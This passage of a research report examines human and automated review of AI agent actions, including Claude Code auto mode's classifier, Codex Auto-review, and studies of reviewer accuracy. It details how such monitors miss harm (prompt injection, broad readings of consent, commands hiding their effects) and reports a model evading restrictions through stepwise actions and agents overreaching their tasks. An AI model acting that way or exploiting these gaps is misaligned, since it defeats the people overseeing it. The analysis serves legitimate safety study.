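Some people want limits on output to be the main safeguard. Naito makes this case in *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), a preprint from March that came before *Flow-by-Flow*. The argument has three premises. People and companies remain legally liable for what AI produces. A person can check only a limited amount in a given time, *C*max. The volume of AI output, *V*, will keep growing beyond that limit. Since the law fixes liability and biology fixes human capacity, volume is the only thing left to adjust:

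*V*eff = min(*V*, *C*max)

*The Supervision Paradox* proposes four measures for work where errors do great harm and no program can verify the result:

- a daily limit on the number of AI-assisted cases that one person may approve
- a ban on approving several cases with one click
- an enforced delay before the approval button becomes active
- ceilings on how much of a process AI may handle by itself and how much it may produce in a given time.

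Of these measures, a daily limit would probably have had the most effect in the Cigna case. A ban on batches would have prevented doctors from signing 50 denials in ten seconds. With a ten-second delay on each claim, the doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months could still have got through them in about 336 hours, roughly two months of full-time work. A limit of 200 claims a day would have cut the doctor's total to fewer than 9,000.

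A ten-second delay before the button becomes active doesn't slow down a careful reviewer who reads for two minutes. But it can't make anyone read, because a reviewer can simply wait for the delay to end.

The weakest premise is that tools can't raise review capacity much. *The Supervision Paradox* argues that somebody must still verify the output of any checking tool, so the burden remains. This overlooks the difference between testing a tool once and checking every result. Suppose a company spends 40 hours testing a program that shows exactly which rows a deletion would remove, and the program saves the reviewer one minute per request. After 2,400 requests, or 24 hours at 100 requests an hour, the program saves the reviewer more time than the tests took. The company has to repeat some tests when the program changes, and the reviewer may miss whatever the program misses, but neither problem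 cancels the gain.

In a later paper, Naito concedes that training, tools and hiring can raise capacity. He argues instead that a load growing by a fixed percentage each year will eventually exceed what steady hiring can handle, which is a much weaker reason for a company to cap its output today. A company can also reduce the load by sending fewer low-risk actions to a person. *The Supervision Paradox* discloses that Naito's company sells advice on AI governance.

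### What a cap costs

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes capping total review time rather than the number of cases. If *K* is the cap, *A* the review time that new work needs in a period and *Q* the backlog, then the backlog in the next period is

*Q*next = max(0, *Q* + *A* − *K*)

The cap guarantees that reviewers never work more than *K*, but it doesn't keep the backlog small. If the cap is 100 hours a week and new work needs 120, the backlog grows by 20 hours each week. After ten weeks it is 200 hours, and a new case waits about two weeks. To prevent this, an institution such as a patent office has to ration what enters the queue.

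Naito estimated the benefit of rationing by simulating 100,000 random combinations of assumptions. With extra hiring and training alone, reviewers became overloaded after a median of five years. Adding a limit on submissions and a charge for complex ones postponed this to eight years. The median gain was zero under pessimistic assumptions about how quickly people learn to get round the charge. Naito had no data to base the assumptions on, so the simulation shows what they imply, not how long a real system would last.

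The same simulation indicates how much work a cap would turn away. By the tenth year, half of all demand exceeded capacity under the full design, compared with 82 per cent under hiring and training alone. By the twentieth year, the figure was above 90 per cent under every strategy. A cap makes this excess wait or keeps it out, whereas without one it gets a superficial review or none. Naito argues that a cap is justified only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes, but doesn't claim that it does in any particular field.

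Limits on a simple count also encourage people to put more into each item. In 2008, the European Patent Office introduced higher fees for applications with many claims. Applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to research that Naito cites. An agent with a limit on tool calls could write one program that does the work of twenty calls. This is another reason to limit severity or review time instead of the number of requests.

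How much a limit disrupts a company's own agents depends on how their tasks are made up of steps. *Green SARC* (2026), a system for controlling what agents spend, tests budgets from a quarter of the expected use to twice that use. It measures the share of steps allowed separately from the share of tasks finished, and the two can differ greatly. For example, if every task takes ten steps, a refused step ends the task and refusals are random, agents finish only 35 per cent of tasks when 90 per cent of steps are allowed. Delaying steps instead of refusing them avoids most of this loss, provided that the delay does no harm.

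### Evidence from agents and from securities trading

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no field trial in which an organisation put a rate ceiling on its working AI agents and measured the effect on harm, delay or the quality of review, though one may exist elsewhere. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, but these are not evidence that a ceiling on severity makes agents safer.

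Stock trading is an older example of software acting much faster than people can check it. The US market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders to the exchanges. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that these brokers need controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. The credit and capital limits resemble a severity budget in which the weights are sums of money.

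On 1 August 2012, faulty software at one of these brokers, Knight Capital, flooded the market with unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, described the failure in its 2013 *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Knight's automated system was processing 212 small customer orders when a router with discontinued code turned them into more than four million orders in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. The SEC announced that Knight traded over 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. That loss averages more than $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

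Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight's risk-monitoring tool had no link to the software that entered orders, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains. When the firm passed its capital limits, orders kept going out while staff searched for the fault.

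Knight therefore had a written limit and a monitor that could measure against it, but no gate to hold the orders. A person watching the monitor would have had to understand the problem and stop the system while it sent 1,500 orders a second. A simple automatic limit could have acted much sooner. For example, a cap of 1,000 market orders per customer order would have stopped the system after about 212,000 orders, roughly 5 per cent of the total.

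Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying most of the findings. This was the SEC's first enforcement of the market access rule, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*. The case is good evidence of how much damage fast software can do without a working ceiling. But it is a single failure, so we can't use it to estimate how often such ceilings prevent losses or how many legitimate orders they block.

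Exchanges also use trading halts, which stop all trading in a share or a whole market after a sharp price move. Economists disagree about whether halts calm a market. A halt gives traders time to find out what has happened, but traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins.

AI agents have no obvious reason to panic before a pause, so that objection applies less to them. Restarting them is a more serious problem. If a company pauses 50 agents for an hour and then releases everything they have requested, the reviewer gets an hour's requests at once, and some of the actions will rest on information that has since changed. The company should release held actions at a rate the reviewer can handle, and have the gate first check that each one still makes sense.

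## Automated reviewers that decide in the person's place

When a company's agents send more requests than its human reviewer can handle, it can have another AI model make most of the decisions instead of slowing the agents down. This automated reviewer doesn't tire as people do, but it makes its own mistakes, and a person may never see the actions it wrongly allows.

The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, released as a research preview in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised running it in isolated environments.

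### Three tiers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

- File reads, text searches and other tools that can't change anything run at once, as does anything the user's own rules allow.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the developer can review them later in version control.
- Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. This covers shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new sub-agents and file changes outside the project.

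At the online shop, the agent could therefore read and edit the code without a check. The classifier would decide whether the agent could put the fix live, email the customers or delete the rows.

A user's old rules could let commands bypass the classifier. A rule that allows all Python commands, for example, exempts any Python program from review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules allowing shell commands, many of them this broad. Auto mode suspends broad rules while it is on but keeps narrow ones. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives `npm test` as an example of a narrow rule that stays in force. If a user has allowed that command and the project's test script empties a database, the script runs without the classifier checking it.

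### Two stages and a list of rules

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers in one word, without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Actions it allows will run. If it flags an action, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second answer determines whether the action runs. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that don't.

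The default rules block actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources or bypass someone else's review. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* divides these rules into hard and soft denials. Nothing the user says can lift a hard denial, such as the one on sending confidential data to outsiders. An exception in the settings can lift a soft denial, and so can a request that describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

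Fixed rules still come before the classifier. If the shop wants a person to approve every command to its production database, it can write an "ask" rule, and the classifier can't approve a matching command. An instruction in the conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've looked", is weaker. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so if the instruction is lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space, the classifier stops enforcing it.

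### What the classifier can and can't see

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because they could contain a persuasive but wrong reason for an action, such as that the user had already agreed to it.

Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls from the classifier's input. A file or web page may contain planted instructions that redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection, and removing the results keeps those instructions from reaching the classifier. The agent still receives the results, so a separate program scans them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

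Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Because its view is restricted, the classifier can't determine whether an agent that cancels a job the user never named looked up the job's number or made it up. At the shop, the classifier would receive the deletion command but not the query results that showed which rows were duplicates.

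Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives the project's standing instructions. When the target of a sweeping deletion appears only in earlier output, the default is to block the command until the agent writes out the exact path.

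### After a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a refusal instead of the result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually tries once more, and the user isn't interrupted. Current versions mostly send the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", which gives the agent less information than the written reasons Anthropic described in March. The user can find the blocked action in a list and approve it.

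After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about the action. If the user approves it, auto mode resumes. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials, while the session count continues until it triggers a pause. Users can't change either limit.

These limits return control to a person only if one is there. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached a limit. By September, Anthropic had changed this so that the agent carries on with its task, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This avoids losing a long job to a few false alarms, but an unattended agent can keep proposing forbidden actions without anyone noticing.

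### Error rates at each stage

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Overreaching actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The calls came from Anthropic employees. The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

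The second stage looks only at actions that the first has flagged and can only release them, so it can't raise the false-alarm rate or lower the miss rate. It cuts false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls, but raises misses from about 7 to 17 per 100 overreaching actions.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare overreaching actions are and how much harm they do. If one call in 1,000 overreaches, the second stage avoids about 780 false alarms for each extra miss. That is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the figure in Turan's cost matrix, but not if it is as bad as 5,000.

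The second stage also makes the limit on denials workable. An agent doing nothing wrong would get 20 denials in about 235 calls at a false-alarm rate of 8.5 per cent, but in about 5,000 calls at 0.4 per cent.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. Seventeen per cent of 52 is only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. (The first-stage figure of 6.6 per cent isn't a whole number of actions, which suggests an average over several runs.) The sample also leaves out any overreaching action that nobody noticed. In a later, larger test, auto mode missed 11 per cent of the commands that Anthropic also showed to 1,053 paid testers, but Anthropic had chosen those commands to be clearly dangerous.

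A miss rate of this size weakens the limit on denials. Suppose an agent keeps proposing equally dangerous versions of a blocked action, and the classifier has an independent 17 per cent chance of missing each one. It would block three in a row only 57 per cent of the time. In the other 43 per cent, a dangerous action would run before anyone was told. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since the classifier will often judge similar commands alike, but the limit can't make up for a poor classifier.

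### Consent read too broadly

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to a force push. Approving one action also doesn't mean approving the next similar one.

The classifier could easily make the same error with the request at the shop. The developer asked the agent to fix the fault and clean up the records, which sounds like permission to delete duplicates. The request doesn't cover a command that matches on surname alone and deletes the addresses of unrelated customers. To tell the two apart, the classifier has to compare the scope of the request with the scope of the command, but it has no information about which rows the command will affect.

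Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. It concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and advises against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. The shop therefore has good reason to write the "ask" rule for its production database.

### From an option to the default

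Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise turn off all permission prompts. But since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans.

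According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan by 12 November. Unattended runs, agents that developers build with Anthropic's software kit, and a configuration for US health-privacy rules still started in manual mode.

Auto mode is now also the default for people who used to approve each action themselves. For them, it is an improvement only if it makes better decisions than they did. Anthropic says its own tests show that it does.

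Anthropic has also changed what the classifier blocks. Since March, it has added many rules, including ones on public links that carry private content and on changes to a website's address records, and has relaxed some others. In March, the classifier blocked uploads straight to a project's main code. It now allows them by default but still checks what they contain. The agent at the shop could therefore upload its fix without a colleague's review, unless the shop's repository requires one.

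### Tests by outside organisations

Two outside organisations have worked with Anthropic to test auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week pilot that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its overall miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Those attacks included some that Apollo had already shared with Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on a separate set that Anthropic never saw.

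Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its automated reviewer on.

This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks, or about one in 1,100, succeeded against the Claude models with no permission checks at all. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so auto mode had almost nothing left to block. In Codex, turning on the automated reviewer cut the success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent, so the test gives better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer than for Anthropic's.

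The comparison between the two companies has other weaknesses. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released that reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex already ran most commands inside a sandbox and asked the user when the agent needed to do something outside it. With Auto-review on, a second Codex agent answers these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Without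 Auto-review, all 720 requests would have gone to the user.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, shows several differences from Claude Code:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reads, edits inside the project, and whatever the user's rules allow | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules allow |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages, tool calls and project instructions | User messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's visible messages |
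| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn of work |
| What happens at the limit | The user decides on the action | Codex ends the turn |
| Published miss rate for overreaching actions | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of artificial cases |

The two miss rates come from different test sets, so they don't show which reviewer is better.

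The reviewers differ more in what they receive. Codex's reviewer can check a job number against the output in which the agent found it, and can run read-only checks. The same access exposes it to hostile text and to the agent's account of its actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

The test for false alarms used actions that users had already approved, and the reviewer agreed with 99.1 per cent of them. If all of those actions were harmless, the false-alarm rate is 0.9 per cent of the reviewed actions. But users approve some harmful actions too, and the test counts a correct refusal of one of these as a false alarm.

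A Codex user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too. It takes the override into account but can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Cursor instead lets the user decide on actions above its risk threshold.

### Commands that hide their effects

Both reviewers judge a command mostly by its text and the conversation around it, so they have the same problem as a rule that matches `npm test`. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its whole history in another.

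Wu and colleagues built Caper, a reviewer that runs each command before deciding whether to keep its changes. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command with no network access, and gives a language model a short report of what happened. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why. EffectMatch does much the same for databases.

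One test compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode, on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files. Harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of the tasks with Caper and in 35.3 to 94.1 per cent with the other systems. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper wrongly blocked 1.0 per cent of the twins. On 682 broader tasks from another benchmark, the gap in harm was narrower, with 6.7 per cent for Caper and 14.8 to 21.2 per cent for the others.

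Caper's developers ran the test independently of Anthropic, but they were evaluating their own system on tasks that suit it. They ran auto mode with one outside company's model as the agent and another's as the classifier, so the results are evidence about auto mode's design, not about the product that people use. Like EffectMatch, Caper can't take back an email or a bank payment.

### Monitoring whole sequences

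Even a reviewer with full information about the effect of every command can miss harm that builds up over several steps, as in the earlier example where customer records end up in a public repository. Both products give the reviewer some of the session's history, but it still decides only whether the next action should run.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model got past restrictions through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused access to it and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is evading a limit set by the user or by a safety rule. If the monitor finds such signs, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and decides whether it should continue.

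Claude Code has a narrower check of this kind. When a sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did, and only adds a warning to the sub-agent's report if it flags a problem.

A monitor can detect a harmful sequence of actions only after enough of it has happened, and pausing the session doesn't undo the earlier steps. So a monitor works best alongside a gate that holds each irreversible action before it runs.

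The published evidence for OpenAI's monitor is limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was of low severity, but it gives no figures. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it hadn't timed out first. OpenAI seems to have rated its severity by what happened rather than by what the command could have done.

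## How people perform when they review agents' work

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in an experiment that put one dangerous command in front of each of 1,053 people.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired the 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

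The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0 per cent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

If reviewers refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous actions they saw, the gate in the earlier example would stop about 10 per cent of all dangerous actions instead of 54 per cent. Unlike Turan's simulated reviewer, these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh.

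### Adding a person to the classifier

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

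If a command had to get past both, they would have stopped 943 (937 + 6), or 89.6 per cent. Adding the person would have raised detection by 0.6 percentage points.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6 per cent, they would have caught about 16. Those commands were probably harder for people too, so a second check by a person helps less than it would if people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes.

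Letting a person overrule the classifier could make things worse. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that it blocked, about 85 per cent. Auto mode hands the decision to the user after three denials in a row, and a user who approved at that rate would let most of the dangerous commands through. People may look more carefully at a request that software has just blocked three times, but the experiment didn't test this.

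### Doubts about the 13.6 per cent

With 1,053 testers, chance could move the result by only about two percentage points either way. The set-up is a bigger reason for doubt, because Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made that product the default.

The testers were also paid to work on an artificial project, so they had less reason to read a prompt than a developer whose own database is at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

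Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. Someone who refused 13.6 per cent of all prompts at random would have scored as well, so the result doesn't establish that the testers could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

The decline over a session is the least certain result, because the people who answered 50 prompts may have differed from those who didn't. Suppose half the testers read carefully and refuse 30 per cent of dangerous commands, while the other half skim and refuse 5 per cent. Early in a session, the average is 17.5 per cent. If only the skimmers get through 50 prompts, the average falls to 5 per cent even though no tester has got worse. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to compare early and late prompts among testers whose sessions were equally long.

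### Studies in which people did better

An independent experiment produced a much higher detection rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports on 113 Americans from outside the software industry who supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions involving email, travel, money and personal data. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, which included reading private messages and buying $12 of travel insurance, went beyond those tasks.

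In one group, 34 people approved or refused each action. They blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching actions and 5.9 per cent of the necessary ones, a difference that random clicking would not produce.

Some of the misses were hardly mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, the group blocked 68 per cent of the overreach.

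Yan's participants had no real money or data at stake either, so a lack of stakes can't be the whole reason Anthropic's testers did so badly. Several other conditions were easier for Yan's participants. More than a third of the actions were overreach, the prompts described each action in plain language, and the session ended after 18 decisions. Deciding on permissions was also their main job rather than an interruption to other work. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

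Two other groups had help, but it did not improve their results:

- For 44 people, an automated reviewer allowed eight necessary actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. These people had fewer decisions to make, and most of what they received deserved refusal, but they blocked only 53.9 per cent of the overreach.
- Another 35 people first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that these rules sent back to them. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on everything.

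People in all three groups reported similarly high control over the assistant. Yan recruited 19 of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the result was similar in the original sample.

Supervising an agent can also protect people from mistakes they would make alone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. People who supervised an agent avoided these traps more often than people who browsed alone in all but two of the 16 tasks. They often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. Their attention also narrowed to the path the agent had chosen, so they were less aware of the rest of the page.

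In *VerificAgent* (2025), human reviewers found and removed all 13 harmful instructions that had got past automated checks and into an agent's stored notes. Reviewers who miss 20 per cent of such instructions would still catch all 13 about one time in 18, so the test is too small to show that people catch nearly all of them. But it suggests that people can do well when they review short, plain-English statements in a batch, away from the agent's other work.

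### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click without reading. But as with doctors' overrides of medication alerts, the rate alone can't prove carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if harmful requests were rare.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse the agent when they have an opinion about what it proposes. Many of these rejections are presumably about the choice of approach and not safety, so the figure doesn't establish that people would spot a dangerous step more often in a plan than in a permission prompt.

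Many users have also arranged to receive fewer prompts. Anthropic's figures for June 2026 and the surrounding months include:

- 5 per cent of active command-line users had a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules for programs such as Python that amount to nearly the same thing.
- The share of users with self-written rules for shell commands was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.
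- 62 per cent of users had at some time turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

These users can't refuse a command they never see, even if they would have noticed a problem with it in a prompt. A comparison between automatic and manual review therefore has to specify what "manual" means. If a developer has a broad rule allowing Python commands, most of the agent's riskier commands may run unreviewed even under "manual" review.

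### Harm in manual and automatic sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on two ten-point scales, one for how severe the agent's harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

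Harm of at least that severity, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 per cent of the flagged auto-mode sessions. Manual sessions had a higher rate of such harm at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are real consequences, which the experiment with the testers lacked. But auto mode was optional at the time, and people who chose it may have been doing different work. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. Users who followed that advice would have put their riskiest work in the manual group, so serious harm would be more common there even if both kinds of review were equally good.

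The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often sessions are flagged in each mode. Suppose the safety systems flag 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking.

Using a model as the grader adds another uncertainty. The classifier is also a model, and if both tend to overlook the same kinds of harm, the grader will undercount the harm that the classifier let through. People could check for this by grading a random sample of sessions without knowing the mode.

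### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints give some idea of how review fails outside experiments. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a website where developers share code and report faults. The researchers classed 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact.

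User review was among the causes in 105 of the 290 reports, mostly because no review took place rather than because a reviewer made the wrong choice. In 80 of the 105, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. A few reports involved both problems.

An attentive reviewer can still miss a danger when the prompt doesn't give enough information. One prompt was for the command `python3 setup.py`, which, like `npm test`, doesn't show what the script will do.

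The reports can't provide a miss rate because people have little reason to report dangerous commands they refused, and nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. An agent also produced the first labels for most of the reports, although the researchers checked them. The figure of 105 describes the kinds of failure users complain about, and the researchers attributed more reports to the model (168) and to the software around it (218).

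### Checking finished work

Some people let the agent finish and then check the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, with 12 people each. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, but the results do not make the product look good.

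In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

The third study asked new participants to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. They could use the web freely and took about four minutes on each answer. They judged 72.9 per cent correctly with the standard display of the agent's steps, and 77.1 per cent with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

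The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small improvement came entirely from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers. But when participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

The three experiments that tested reviewers with both good and bad items, or with dangerous commands alone, compare as follows:

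| | How common the bad items were | Bad items caught | Good items refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan's group that decided on every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, standard display | Half | 54% | 8% |

Reviewers caught far more when bad items were common. People tend to miss rare targets, which may explain part of the difference, but the studies also differed in their tasks, time available and participants. Anthropic's experiment best matched how rare dangerous actions are in an agent's ordinary work, although its testers had less reason to care than a developer would.

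*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that confidence was a poor guide, in this case in programming. The researchers gave 36 people Python tasks and a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks didn't reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't expose the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

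This supports part of Romanchuk and Bondar's argument that reviewers rely on whatever is quickest to check. In interviews before the experiment, one user said they looked through little of an agent's work unless something wasn't working. A reviewer with that habit would notice a crash but not a program that deletes the wrong rows without raising an error.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

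Fewer permission prompts can mean more work at a later checkpoint. Anthropic reports that business users in auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged into the main code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked developers to use AI to double their output within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

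Review did not keep up:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number of unreviewed pull requests rose roughly ninefold. The number of reviewers rose only by half, so the load on each doubled.

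The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This resembles the earlier example of a reviewer who handles a fixed number of requests properly and approves the rest unread. However, a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong.

Two common measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests merged into the main code slipped from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither figure measures the share of faults that reviewers miss. A steady merge rate could mean that the code and the review were as good as before, or that the code got worse and reviewers became more lenient. Reverts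 count only the faults that somebody finds and chooses to fix by undoing the change.

Developers can also repair a fault with a new pull request. At the usage reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had risen to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or with new ones in AI-written code. But they found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

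There is also some evidence that reviewers weren't especially lenient towards AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those marked as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to review. Reviewers seem instead to have had too much to review overall.

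### Mixed evidence from other projects

Other studies disagree about whether AI-written code gets less attention:

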